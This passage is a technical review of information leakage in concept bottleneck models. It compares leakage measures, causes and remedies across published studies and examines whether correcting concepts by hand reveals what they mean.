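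Makonnen and colleagues tested the mutual information estimate on artificial data in which they leaked extra information into the concept values at 30 controlled levels. The estimates generally fell as the true leakage fell, most steadily with XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. A few were negative, which mutual information can't be, and they attribute these to noise and implementation limits. The test shows that the estimate usually moves in the right direction, but not that a reading of 0.3 bits, for example, is accurate.

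Leakage is harder to estimate in concept embedding models because each concept is a vector. The estimators' error depends on the number of dimensions, so subtracting an estimate for a single true label from one for a 16-number vector would mix two different errors. Parisini and colleagues instead compare across models how much information the vectors carry about the answer, without subtracting. This quantity rose and fell with answer accuracy, whereas concept accuracy did not.

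### How well the scores predict the effect of corrections

To validate their scores, Parisini and colleagues trained at least 60 models in each of eight settings and correlated the scores with the intervention score. Six of the settings use three synthetic datasets, each in one version with weakly related concepts and one with strongly related concepts. The other two use the bird photographs and HAM10K, a set of skin-lesion images with 18 concepts, where the model predicts whether a lesion is malignant.

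| Setting | CTL | ICL | Oracle Impurity Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy, weakly related concepts | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| dSprites, unrelated concepts | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 3dshapes, unrelated concepts | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| TabularToy, strongly related concepts | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites, strongly related concepts | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3dshapes, strongly related concepts | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
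| Birds | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

CTL correlated more strongly with the intervention score than the older impurity score did in all eight settings, and its correlation was always statistically significant. Parisini and colleagues say that both their scores systematically outperform the older one, but ICL was slightly behind it in three settings. The strength of CTL's correlation also varies. At 0.84, CTL accounts for about 70 per cent of the variation in the intervention score, and at 0.49, about a quarter. The weakest result is for skin lesions, the only medical dataset in the comparison.

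They also checked the scores on hard models, which by their definition have no leakage. CTL and ICL were close to zero. The Oracle Impurity Score was well above zero, at levels similar to those of models that leaked a good deal, and it varied widely when they recomputed it for the same model. The Niche Impurity Score, a related measure that tests whether the values of groups of other concepts reveal a given concept, was high for hard models and tended to be lower for models that leaked more. Hard models may still leak, however, since Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier evidence of a weaker leak through rounded values.

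The validation therefore supports using CTL to rank ordinary soft models on the same task. Parisini and colleagues conclude that one model leaks more than another only if one of its two scores is clearly higher and the other is at least about equal. When one score is higher and the other is lower, they draw no conclusion.

### Four causes

Parisini and colleagues then used the scores to test four causes of leakage. They used only encoders that could learn the concepts well, so that poor concept learning wouldn't confound the results.

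**Weak concept supervision.** Leakage fell as λ, the weight on the concept labels, increased, but it levelled off above zero. Training became unreliable at λ values of about 10 and higher. On TabularToy, only three of five training runs reached 90 per cent accuracy on the answers at λ = 10, 20 or 50, and on 3dshapes leakage rose again. Each type of model therefore has a range of λ in which leakage is lowest, and developers can use CTL and ICL to find it.

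**Concept values that can carry extra information.** Soft values can carry more information than a yes-or-no concept needs, and raw scores can carry more than probabilities. The lowest leakage across the tested values of λ was higher for raw scores than for probabilities on every dataset, and raising λ reduced leakage less in raw-score models. Both kinds of model leaked heavily when λ was small.

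Concept embedding models have even more room for leakage, and they respond differently to stronger supervision. As λ rose, the leakage in their concept probabilities fell, but their vectors gained information about other concepts. A developer who monitored only the probabilities would wrongly conclude that stronger supervision had fixed the leakage.

Training with corrections can add another kind of leakage to these models. A correction always selects the vector that matches the true label, so the model can improve its corrected answers by storing more information about the answer in that vector than in the other one. Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage. They found it on TabularToy and the birds but not on the other three datasets, and it was stronger when λ was high and corrections were frequent during training. A model with this leakage can respond very well to corrections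 partly because the right vector contains more information about the answer.

**Missing concepts.** They removed some concepts from each of the five datasets and trained models at three levels of λ, which gave 15 comparisons. The table shows how well a label predictor could do using the true concepts that remained.

| Dataset | Concepts kept | Accuracy from the true concepts kept |
|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | 2 of 3 | 78.6% |
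| dSprites | 3 of 5 | 74.9% |
| 3dshapes | 4 of 6 | 65.5% |
| Birds | 22 of 112 | 83.6% |
| Skin lesions | 10 of 18 | 84.0% |

Models with the full lists were at least 99.9 per cent accurate in every case. Models with the shortened lists leaked more in 14 of the 15 comparisons. When λ was small, they were about as accurate as models with the full lists, because leakage made up for the missing concepts. When λ was large, their accuracy fell. A developer who saw only the accuracy at small λ could not tell that the list was incomplete.

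**A label predictor that is too simple.** A linear label predictor is easy to read, but a weighted sum can't represent every rule. Suppose the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts holds. With true values of 0 and 1, no weighted sum with a single cut-off gives the right answer in all four cases. An encoder can get round this by adjusting the concept values:

| First concept | Second concept | Answer | Learned values | Sum |
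|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0, 0 | 0 |
| yes | no | yes | 1, 0.45 | 1.45 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.45, 1 | 1.45 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.55, 0.55 | 1.10 |

All the values round correctly, and a cut-off of 1.25 on their sum gives the right answer every time. Part of the rule has moved from the label predictor into the concept values, where someone reading the weights can't find it. The concept list is complete, so adding concepts would not address the cause.

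To test this, Parisini and colleagues made the rules of the three synthetic tasks more complicated and kept the linear label predictor. Leakage was higher in seven of nine comparisons, and raising λ generally didn't make up for the mismatch. The TabularToy evidence is doubtful. The altered rule, as published, amounts to "the third concept holds, and so does at least one of the others". A linear predictor can compute that exactly by giving the third concept twice the weight of each of the others. Yet a linear predictor trained on the true concepts reportedly reached only 68.7 per cent accuracy, so the published formula may contain an error. The same kind of predictor reached 80.7 per cent on dSprites and 85.9 per cent on 3dshapes.

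Moreau and colleagues found the same effect in the opposite direction when they replaced the linear label predictor of their news classifier with a more flexible one that learns a curve for each concept. Label accuracy barely changed, from 98.0 to 98.1 per cent, but CTL fell from 0.208 to 0.145 and concept error halved.

A missing concept and an overly simple label predictor both lower accuracy and raise leakage. Developers can tell them apart by training label predictors on the true concept values, starting with a linear one and moving to more flexible ones. If only the flexible ones predict the label well, the linear predictor was too simple. If none does, the concept list is probably incomplete.

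### Readings from 2026

Moreau and colleagues compared four kinds of bottleneck model built on CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. Three of their datasets contain news articles or short encyclopaedia texts, and the fourth covers 15 of the bird species. The table gives CTL for the smaller version of CLIP.

| Model | AG News | DBpedia | N24News | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent training | 0.028 | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
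| Label-free (joint training, modified concept loss) | 0.212 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.063 |
| CT-CBM (selected concepts, side channel during training) | 0.244 | 0.448 | 0.377 | 0.029 |
| f-CBM (CTL penalty, flexible label predictor) | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.026 |

On the three text datasets, the label-free and CT-CBM models leaked roughly 8 to 17 times as much as the independently trained ones. The differences on the bird dataset were much smaller. f-CBM had the lowest scores, but it is trained directly to reduce an estimate of CTL, so a low CTL is weaker evidence of low leakage for f-CBM than for the other models. With the larger version of CLIP, the independent model has a CTL of 0.922 on AG News, which looks like a misprint because its CTL is no more than 0.042 on the other datasets.

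The concept labels also affect these figures, and most of the labels came from similarity scores that other networks computed, not from people. CTL counts only information beyond the label, so if a similarity score for "athletic performance" already reflects whether an article is about sport or food, a model that copies the score has a CTL of zero.

In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) tested different architectures on images of cartoon robots, which a model must sort into two invented types. They know the rule that assigns the types, so they can control which concepts are missing. The results below come from a single training run, with a list of 12 concepts that leaves out some of the foot shapes in the test images.

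| Model | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck model | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| ProbCBM (concepts as probability distributions over vectors) | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| ECBM (concepts and answer share one image encoding) | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The order of the first three agrees with the finding that richer concept representations leak more. ECBM seems almost free of leakage, but Skirzyński and colleagues explain that it predicts the answer from the image, not from its concepts, until someone makes a correction. Extra information in the concept values is therefore of little use for predicting the answer. A network that predicts concepts as an extra output beside the answer could score near zero for the same reason. CTL is informative about a model's reasoning only if the answer depends on the concept values.

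The researchers also ran a test that checks this dependence. They selected concepts as if to correct them, but supplied the model's own predictions, rounded to yes or no. No concept changed its rounded value, so a model that relied only on yes-or-no values should have given the same answers. The accuracy on the selected robots changed as follows with the same 12 concepts:

- The standard model did not change.
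- The concept embedding model lost 18.0 percentage points.
- ProbCBM lost 17.7 points.
- ECBM lost 6.0 points, because the replacement made it switch from the image to its concepts.

The selection favoured robots whose answers a correction was likely to change, so the losses across all robots would be smaller. The result for the standard model suggests that its label predictor receives only rounded values. The model's CTL of 0.052 may therefore describe information in its concept probabilities that never affects its answers.

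## Whether leakage can be removed, and at what cost

The simplest remedy for leakage is to round each concept value to yes or no before the label predictor receives it. Parisini and colleagues hold that a model with rounded values and independent training cannot, by definition, leak. But in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei and colleagues found that even random yes-or-no concepts captured much of the data, and concluded that leakage may always be a problem, whatever form the concept values take.

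### What a yes or no can carry

The experiment with random concepts doesn't show that rounded values leak. Its yes-or-no values were the labels that the random boundaries assigned, not an encoder's predictions, so none held information beyond its true label. The values predicted the answer because there were many of them. Together, k yes-or-no values can carry up to k bits, so ten boundaries can sort images into as many as 1,024 groups, and a label predictor can learn which groups contain mostly even digits. The 112 bird attributes identify a species in the same way, as their designers intended.

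Rounded values can leak information if they differ from their concept labels in a pattern that the label predictor can use. Identifying one of 200 bird species takes 7.6 bits, so eight yes-or-no values are enough. Some methods pass an approximate training signal back through the rounding step, which lets a developer train the encoder on the final answer with rounding in place. The encoder could then use eight of the 112 attributes as a code for the species. If those eight matched their labels only half the time, each photograph would have about four more wrong attributes, and the concept error would rise from the 3.4 per cent that Koh and colleagues measured to about 7 per cent. A developer with no other model for comparison might attribute this error to the photographs.

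A weaker leak can arise even if the encoder is trained without the answer. In the invented dataset of knees, suppose the encoder finds every spur in grades 2 and 3 but misses half of the faint spurs in grade 1. If a knee has a spur but the encoder outputs "no", its grade must be 1. Makonnen and colleagues measure leakage as the information about the answer beyond what the true concepts provide. Here it is 0.16 bits, compared with 0.79 for the soft scores. CTL would be zero, because missing those spurs loses more information about the grade than it adds.

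Independent training keeps the label predictor from exploiting this pattern, since it learns from true labels and treats every "no" as a real "no". Under sequential training, it could learn that some knees marked "no" are grade 1. Rounding and independent training together therefore justify Parisini and colleagues' claim about how the model reaches its answer, although the rounded values may still contain errors that correlate with the answer.

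### Recovering the accuracy that rounding loses

Hard models are usually less accurate than soft ones. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) attributes the gap to missing concepts and to encoders that predict each concept separately. An encoder that treats "fur" and "scales" as independent gives some probability to an animal having both. A soft label predictor can learn that the two probabilities belong to mutually exclusive concepts, but a hard one doesn't receive the probabilities.

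Their remedy for the second cause is an autoregressive encoder, which predicts each concept from the image and the concepts already predicted. To classify an image, the model draws 200 sets of yes-or-no values from these predictions, computes an answer for each set and averages the answers. The probabilities affect the result only as doubt about whether a concept is present. A code such as 0.62 for a grade 1 spur would not help this model, because 38 per cent of the draws would contain no spur.

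The table gives their results on the birds. In the concept column, a photograph is correct only if all 112 attributes are right, which is stricter than usual.

| Model | All attributes correct | Species correct |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

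The autoregressive model came within a percentage point of the best soft model on species and was far better on attributes. It was also the most accurate at computing a hospital early-warning score from patients' vital signs (48.5 per cent against 48.0 for the best soft models).

The hard and soft bird models differed in two other ways, which makes them harder to compare. The hard models used a two-layer network to predict the label, while the soft ones used a single linear layer. The hard encoder also trained for 150 passes through the data and the soft encoders for 60. Leakage can't explain the 20-point gap between the attribute scores of the soft independent encoder and the plain hard encoder, because both learn only from concept labels. Longer training may explain it, since the two encoders scored exactly the same on the hospital data, where both trained for 20 passes.

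Other researchers found a larger loss of accuracy on the birds when they tested the autoregressive model. Almudévar and colleagues, using only some of the attributes, measured 75.5 per cent against 77.6 for a standard soft model. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* reports 67.0 per cent against 73.8, and training took 14 times as long as for the standard model. A later variant, the stochastic concept bottleneck model, learns one joint distribution over all the concepts to avoid predicting them slowly in sequence. It was 4.1 points less accurate than the standard model in the first of these comparisons and 3.2 points less in the second.

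Almudévar and colleagues also found that the autoregressive model's internal scores, before rounding, held about as much unnamed information as a standard model's. The label predictor can't use that information, but a radiologist who reads the probabilities instead of the rounded values may still misinterpret them.

### Keeping doubt without keeping the code

Rounding also discards real uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues tried to preserve it with Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, and the Monte Carlo version keeps doing so when the model is in use. The same image goes through the encoder many times and gets a slightly different score each time.

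The paper tests two ways of combining the passes. One averages the scores, and the other rounds each score to yes or no and then takes the share of passes that gave "yes". Only the second removed the leakage in the paper's tests, although the abstract describes the result simply as soft predictions without leaked information. The table shows the label predictor's accuracy.

| Data | Soft scores | Average of soft scores | Share of "yes" votes | Rounded once |
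|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four clusters, concept irrelevant to the answer | 85.6% | 83.7% | 49.7% | 49.5% |
| Odd or even, with the two named digits missing | 67.3% | 64.9% | 50.2% | 50.5% |
| Overlapping clusters, where doubt about the concept predicts the answer | 99.7% | 99.3% | 95.2% | 51.9% |

In the first dataset, the clusters at heights 1 and 2 are both clearly in the upper half of the plane. Nearly every pass outputs "yes" for both, so the share of "yes" votes no longer reveals which cluster a point is in, although an average of soft scores still does.

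In the third dataset, the points with one of the two answers lie where nobody could tell which concept label applies. The votes split there, and the label predictor learns to recognise the split. Lockhart and colleagues count this as a benefit. But the share of votes predicts the answer much better than the concept label does, and the difference would count as leakage under CTL. Whether it is a fault depends on whether a concept value should show only the concept or also how hard the concept was to judge in that input. The evidence for the method consists of its developers' experiments with artificial clusters and handwritten digits.

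### Limiting what each soft value can hold

Almudévar and colleagues keep the concept values soft and add a term they found missing from the training objective. The term penalizes I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ), the information that the score Zⱼ contains about the input X once the true concept Cⱼ is known. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty reduces to half the squared distance between the encoder's score and a fixed target, +3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. A weight γ sets the penalty's strength. The encoder also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score, which blurs small differences.

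The earlier code for arthritis grades uses raw scores of 4.6, 6.9 and 9.2 for grades 1, 2 and 3. These would incur penalties of 1.3, 7.6 and 19.2, while the code can reduce the loss on the answer by at most about 1.1 per knee with a spur. Scores of 2, 3 and 4 would incur penalties of only 0.5, 0 and 0.5, but the noise would make them hard to tell apart. A weak penalty can therefore leave a usable code in place, and a strong one should remove it.

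To test this, Almudévar and colleagues left some facts about each image out of the concept list and measured how much of the uncertainty about those facts the scores removed, beyond what the true concepts removed. Each cell of the table gives this leakage, then accuracy on the answer, both in per cent. MPI3D has images of a robot arm holding objects, and CIFAR-10 has small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle.

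| Dataset | Standard model | Weak penalty | Medium penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1 / 99.9 | 10.7 / 92.7 | 6.7 / 46.0 | 0.0 / 24.9 |
| 3dshapes | 18.1 / 100.0 | 2.5 / 100.0 | 0.2 / 32.2 | 0.0 / 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5 / 73.8 | 18.0 / 72.4 | 18.1 / 70.8 | 17.6 / 70.5 |
| Birds | 3.8 / 77.6 | 3.4 / 78.3 | 2.8 / 77.4 | 2.4 / 73.5 |

On the two datasets of simple scenes, the strong penalty removed all measured leakage, and accuracy fell to about the level of the autoregressive and stochastic models (24.2 per cent on MPI3D and 29.7 on 3dshapes). Almudévar and colleagues argue that this drop is not a defect, because it shows that the answers had depended on information outside the named concepts. On CIFAR-10 the penalty had almost no effect on leakage, and they acknowledge that leakage is difficult to remove completely when images vary widely. On the bird dataset,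 measured leakage was low to begin with, and the fall from 3.8 to 2.4 is small relative to the spread of about 1 between runs.

The 3dshapes result with a weak penalty is a reason for caution about low leakage readings. Measured leakage fell to 2.5 per cent, but the model still got every answer right, which it could not have done from the named concepts alone. The scores evidently still carried the object's shape, which is the answer, while the measure covers only the withheld facts (the colours of the floor and the wall).

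The penalty worked best on information irrelevant to the task, such as the object's vertical position in MPI3D. The standard model's scores removed 7.4 per cent of the uncertainty about this position, and the penalised models' scores removed none at any penalty strength. Concept accuracy hardly changed, falling from 96.3 to 95.8 per cent on the birds under the strongest penalty. All these figures come from the method's developers. The f-CBM model of Moreau and colleagues follows a similar strategy with its CTL penalty.

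### Restricting what the label predictor can use

Another approach leaves leaked information in the concept values but controls how the label predictor uses it. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, use a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a tree on the true yes-or-no concepts, with a minimum number of examples at the end of each branch.
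2. For each branch, try to add further questions about the encoder's probabilities for the concepts already on that branch, under the same minimum.
3. Keep the new questions where they help, and mark them as leaky.

The original tree stopped when yes-or-no concepts could no longer usefully divide the examples. Any new question must therefore rely on information beyond the yes-or-no values, so the amount by which it reduces uncertainty is an estimate of the leakage in bits. In one experiment with handwritten digits, the method extended three of the tree's 15 branches. The question with the most leakage reduced uncertainty by 0.23 bits and raised its branch's accuracy from 45 to 58 per cent. With probabilities from a jointly trained encoder, a question on the same branch reduced uncertainty by 0.97 bits and raised accuracy to 81 per cent.

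In identifying bird species from 45 of the attributes, the yes-or-no tree was 46.5 per cent accurate, the tree with marked extensions 47.4 per cent, and a tree that could use soft values everywhere 55.6 per cent. Confining leakage to marked branches therefore lost most of the accuracy that leakage could add. A network without concepts reached 84.4 per cent.

A marked question can still mislead its reader. In one example, the original tree can't separate two species of woodpecker, and the added question is whether the probability of a solid breast pattern is at least 70 per cent. Every bird of a species has the same attribute labels in this dataset, and the two species are on the same branch because their labels match for every attribute tested there, including this one. The probability therefore separates them by something else in the photographs, although Ragkousis and Parbhoo present the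 question as an intuitive rule about how likely each species is to have the pattern. The tree shows where leakage enters the decision but doesn't identify the leaked information.

GlanceNets, which Marconato, Passerini and Teso introduced in 2022, reject inputs that are prone to leakage. A model whose only concepts are "is a 4" and "is a 5" can reject an image of a 7 instead of inferring its parity from small differences between the two scores. Ragkousis and Parbhoo object that the method relies on assumptions about how the concepts are distributed. Rejection also can't help with ordinary inputs that look like the training data, such as the knees with coded spur scores.

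CREAM, the model in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, restricts which concepts each answer can depend on. The designer draws a graph of permitted links, and the network has no other connections. In a dataset of clothing images, "T-shirt", "pullover" and "shirt" depend only on the concept "tops", so information about T-shirts hidden in the value for "shoes" can't reach the "T-shirt" output.

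The eight concepts in this dataset allow at most 60 per cent accuracy. Without restrictions on the links between concepts and answers, the model reached 90.3 per cent, a surplus of 30 points from leakage. Forcing the probabilities of rival concepts to sum to 1 reduced the surplus to 7.6 points. When the model was restricted to the permitted links, accuracy was about 57 per cent and the surplus was zero, although the concepts stayed soft.

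This is good evidence that the links matter, but it comes from CREAM's developers and from one dataset, the only one they used on which a surplus could show. Restricting the links blocks leakage through unrelated concepts but not through the concept that an answer is supposed to use. For example, the value for "tops" could differ slightly between T-shirts, pullovers and shirts, and even a linear label predictor can assign three classes to three ranges of one number. In these experiments, this kind of leakage did not push accuracy above the ceiling.

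### Missing concepts and side channels

The same dataset shows how much accuracy the remedies lose and why. A second version adds three concepts about seasons, which together with the first eight fully determine the type of clothing. The table gives the share of correct answers in each version.

| Model | 8 concepts | 11 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor given the true concepts | 60.0% | 100.0% |
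| Standard soft model | 91.2% | 92.0% |
| Autoregressive (rounded) | 52.3% | 90.7% |
| Stochastic (rounded) | 57.7% | 90.8% |
| CREAM without a side channel | 57.1% | 92.3% |
| CREAM with a side channel | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| Network without concepts | 92.7% | 92.7% |

The three models that resist leakage were at most two points below a network without concepts when they had the complete list, but at least 35 points below it with the shorter list. All three were then under the 60 per cent ceiling. The standard model lost less than a point when the three concepts were removed, because leakage made up for them.

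A side channel recovers the lost accuracy without hiding extra information in the named concepts. Havasi and colleagues add up to 100 unnamed yes-or-no values, trained to capture whatever else helps predict the answer. They also train a small network to guess the unnamed values from the named ones, so a user can switch the side channel off and get an answer that depends only on the named concepts. On the bird and hospital data, the model with the side channel matched the soft model's accuracy, and with the channel off it performed like a model that never had one.

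Comparing the two modes gives an estimate of how complete the concept list is:

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

C is the share of the available information about the answer y that the concepts c provide, where x is the input. In the four-animal example, "has legs" provides one of the two bits needed, so C is 0.5. If the side channel misses useful information in the image, the estimate of C will make the list of concepts look more complete than it is.

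This design does not give the unnamed values a meaning, and they may overlap with the named ones. A common countermeasure is to force the two to be uncorrelated, but, as concept whitening showed, uncorrelated values can still share information. Mahinpei and colleagues therefore recommend minimising the mutual information between units, at least where the underlying concepts are independent. Even this is not sufficient. In Verghese and colleagues' counterexample to benign leakage, the unnamed unit shares no information with the value for "has legs", yet the two together reveal whether the animal has scales.

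CREAM instead limits how much the answer depends on its side channel, which has one unnamed number for each class. During training it switches the whole channel off at random, so that the label predictor learns to use the concepts where it can. The researchers measure the concepts' share of the model's total predictive power and recommend keeping it above one half. In the clothing dataset with eight concepts, accuracy stayed close to that of a network without concepts even when the channel was off for nearly all of training. The named concepts alone allow at most 60 per cent accuracy, so at least 32 of every 100 answers must be correct only because of the unnamed numbers.

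The 11-concept version avoids this dependence by naming the missing information, but someone has to discover what is missing and label it. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest using leakage as a guide. If soft values predict the answer much better than yes-or-no values do, the concept list probably needs work, and experts can try to split a broad concept into more informative ones. A developer following this advice would first train a leaky model to find out which concepts to add.

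## Whether correcting concepts by hand tests what they mean

Developers who can't or don't want to remove all leakage still need to know whether a named value means what its name suggests. Both sides of the dispute use interventions to find out. The argument is that if setting "bone spur" to its true value makes the arthritis grade more accurate, the model must be using that value as a statement about bone spurs. Espinosa Zarlenga treats the response to correction as a practical test of whether a model bases its answer on its concepts or merely outputs them alongside the answer. Critics of leakage argue that if a model gets worse when someone corrects it, its values must have meant something else.

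### Corrections on x-rays and birds

Koh and colleagues simulated the expert by copying each correction from the test labels. On the x-rays, they corrected the ten signs in a fixed order chosen on validation data. Correcting two signs cut the error on the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

On the birds, the researchers corrected related attributes together, such as those for wing colour, because a person can judge them all with one look at the wing. They took the groups in random order, so many corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird, and accuracy did not rise much until they had corrected several groups. Some label predictors had learned from raw scores, which have no natural "true" value. For these, the researchers set each score to the 95th percentile of its usual values if the attribute was present and to the 5th if it was absent.

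| Training | Knee x-rays | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Best of the three with all ten signs corrected, slightly worse with none | Largest gains |
| Sequential | Improved | Improved, but less |
| Joint, raw scores | Improved | Did not improve |
| Joint, probabilities | Not tested | Improved, but started from a higher error (22.4% against 19.9%) |
| Joint, λ = 0.01 (control) | Slightly worse after correction | Not tested as a control |

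The pattern follows from how the label predictors were trained. The independent predictor learned from true concept values, which are what a correction supplies. The sequential and joint predictors learned from predicted values, so a correction can be unlike any input in their training.

One result does not fit this explanation. When Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer label predictor for the x-rays with a linear one, corrections helped less, even under independent training, where the encoder and its concept errors stayed the same. They could not explain why. How much corrections help therefore depends partly on the form of the label predictor, whatever the concept values mean.

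They also stressed that an intervention changes the model's value for a concept, not the concept itself. They called the bird results optimistic because the simulated expert never makes a mistake. Another reason for caution is that the "true" attributes are set by majority vote within each species, so each correction passes on what is typical of the species, and correcting all the groups identifies it. Some of the improvement therefore comes from an expert who already knows the species.

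### Correcting everything removes the encoder

Once someone has corrected every concept in a strict bottleneck, the answer is f(c), and the encoder no longer affects it. Accuracy at that point measures only the label predictor. An independently trained model would be just as accurate after these corrections even if its encoder had learned nothing.

When someone corrects only some of the concepts, the answer still depends on the encoder's values for the rest. The table shows how often the car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light acts correctly with each of two encoders, when the four kinds of scene are equally common. Before any correction, the car acts correctly in every scene with either encoder.

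| Concepts corrected | Encoder that swaps the two concepts | Encoder that reports every hazard as a red light |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Pedestrian only | 75% | 100% |
| Red light only | 75% | 75% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |

The swapped encoder labels a red light on an empty road as "pedestrian, no red light". If a user corrects only the pedestrian value, neither hazard is marked, and the car drives on. The second encoder never detects a pedestrian, yet a tester who corrects pedestrians first and red lights second would see perfect accuracy at every step. So the order of corrections can determine whether the test catches a wrong meaning.

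The size of the gain is also ambiguous, since corrections help most where the encoder made the most mistakes. In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), a study of cancer imaging with concept labels for 10 per cent of the training data, correcting the wrong concepts raised the diagnostic AUC by 0.011 for masses, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.139 for lung nodules. The nodule diagnosis responded best to correction, but this may also mean that the nodule concepts were the least reliable.

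### Why corrections can make a model worse

A concept's exact score carries the leaked information, and correcting the score by hand erases it. In the invented knee dataset, correcting "bone spur" replaces the scores 0.62, 0.80 and 0.97, which revealed the grade, with 1. The label predictor would treat a 1 like 0.97, the closest of those scores, and assign grade 3 to every knee with a spur. Accuracy would fall from 100 to 67 per cent, even though every rounded concept value was already correct.

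Parisini and colleagues found this pattern in a two-concept task, where they compared a hard model with two soft ones that leaked to different degrees. The hard model's accuracy rose with each correction, and the more a soft model leaked, the worse it responded to correction. They conclude that a poor response detects leakage with "perfect specificity", meaning that models without leakage never respond poorly, but with poor sensitivity, so a good response does not rule out leakage.

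Their intervention score, which compares the fully corrected model with a predictor trained on true concepts, does not detect the leak in the knee example. That predictor cannot distinguish the three grades either, so both models reach 67 per cent and the score is zero. When the concept list is incomplete, a tester also has to look at the fall in accuracy.

The claim of perfect specificity is too strong, because correcting concepts can lower accuracy even when there is no leakage. Suppose the answer is "yes" if at least one of three concepts holds, and the encoder outputs 0.7 for every concept that is present and 0.3 for every absent one. These values carry exactly the information in the labels, so there is no leakage. They sum to 0.9 when no concept holds and at least 1.3 otherwise, so a label predictor with a cut-off of 1.1 is always right. Correction replaces the values with 1 and 0. An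 input with exactly one concept then has a sum of 1, which is below the cut-off, and the model wrongly answers "no". If the concepts are independent and each holds half the time, accuracy drops from 100 to 62.5 per cent.

Parisini and colleagues' conclusion probably holds for the models they studied, because encoders that learn their concepts well, as theirs did, mostly give values near 0 or 1. It is less certain where the concepts are hard to see. Bunnell et al. (2024), in *Learning a Clinically-Relevant Concept Bottleneck for Lesion Detection in Breast Ultrasound*, used the standard terms with which radiologists describe breast lesions as concepts. For their linear model without a side channel, the AUC for cancer was 0.863 without corrections, 0.885 with minimal corrections and 0.839 with maximal ones. The confidence intervals overlap, but maximal correction made all their models worse.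 They suspect this happened because the label predictor was trained on soft values, so the corrected inputs fell outside its training data. Leakage would cause the same drop, and the AUC figures alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

As a control, the tester could supply a value that the encoder typically gives when the concept is present or absent, instead of 0 or 1. In the timid model, those values are 0.7 and 0.3, and accuracy would stay at 100 per cent. In the knee model, a typical "yes" of 0.80 would still send every spur to a single grade, and accuracy would fall to 67 per cent.

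### Leaky models that respond well

A concept embedding model can respond well to corrections despite leakage. Correcting a concept selects one of its two vectors but leaves the extra information in that vector intact, so if both vectors hold plenty of information about the answer, the model can stay accurate under any correction. Parisini and colleagues found such models with severe leakage and an intervention score of zero.

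With alignment leakage, which can develop when training includes corrections, the correction itself can deliver the answer. To measure it, Parisini and colleagues call the vector that matches the true label aligned and the other unaligned, and compute, averaged over concepts,

[I(c⁺ aligned; y) − I(c⁺ unaligned; y) + I(c⁻ aligned; y) − I(c⁻ unaligned; y)] / H(y)

The result lies between −2 and 2, and a positive value means that the vectors a correct intervention selects contain more information about the answer y. Suppose a model with such leakage gives "white wings" a probability of 0.1 for a bird that has them, so the label predictor receives a mixture that is nine-tenths the less informative vector. When an expert corrects the value, the more informative vector replaces the mixture and the model names the species. The model then seems to the expert to have reasoned from the colour of the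 wings, although the extra information in the vector may explain its answer.

It is unclear how much alignment leakage contributes to these models' good response to corrections. Embedding models trained without random corrections respond only mildly to later ones. This fits alignment leakage, but it also fits Espinosa Zarlenga's explanation that random corrections teach the label predictor to use the part of the representation that a correction changes. Parisini and colleagues say only that mechanisms like alignment leakage "may help explain" the good response.

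Espinosa Zarlenga plotted accuracy against the share of concepts corrected, using the shortened list of 22 bird attributes. Some leaky models gained about as much from correction as the independent model, or more, including embedding models trained with random corrections and hybrids with few unnamed units. Correction never raised the accuracy of other leaky models, including joint models with raw scores, hybrids with 500 unnamed units and embedding models trained without random corrections. With the full list of 112 attributes, correction improved all of these models, but those that had not improved with 22 attributes gained less than the independent model.

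This disproves the general claim that leaky models cannot be corrected. But the same curves support Parisini and colleagues' warning. After several corrections, his 500-unit hybrid, trained with L_int (the loss on the fully corrected model), was more accurate than the independent model with all 22 attributes corrected. He himself takes this as a sign that the hybrid's bottleneck leaks.

Adding L_int also made the unresponsive models on the 22-attribute task respond to corrections. But L_int trains a model to do well when its concepts are corrected, which is what the test measures, and its weight was chosen by the area under the correction curve on validation data. A good curve therefore shows that training worked, but is weak evidence about what the concepts mean. The loss also cannot protect information that a correction erases. On a set of animal photographs, using 9 of 85 concepts, joint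 models with one probability per concept trained with L_int beat the independent model before any correction, but lost accuracy as concepts were corrected.

His network without a concept loss also became correctable. It still learned from the concept labels, because L_int set its 22 chosen neurons to the true values during training, which taught the rest of the network what a 1 in each position stands for. The network responds to corrections even though its own values predict the named concepts much less well (an AUC of 81 per cent, against about 94 for models with a concept loss). This is what one would expect if the test mostly measures the label predictor.

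### Who chooses the corrections

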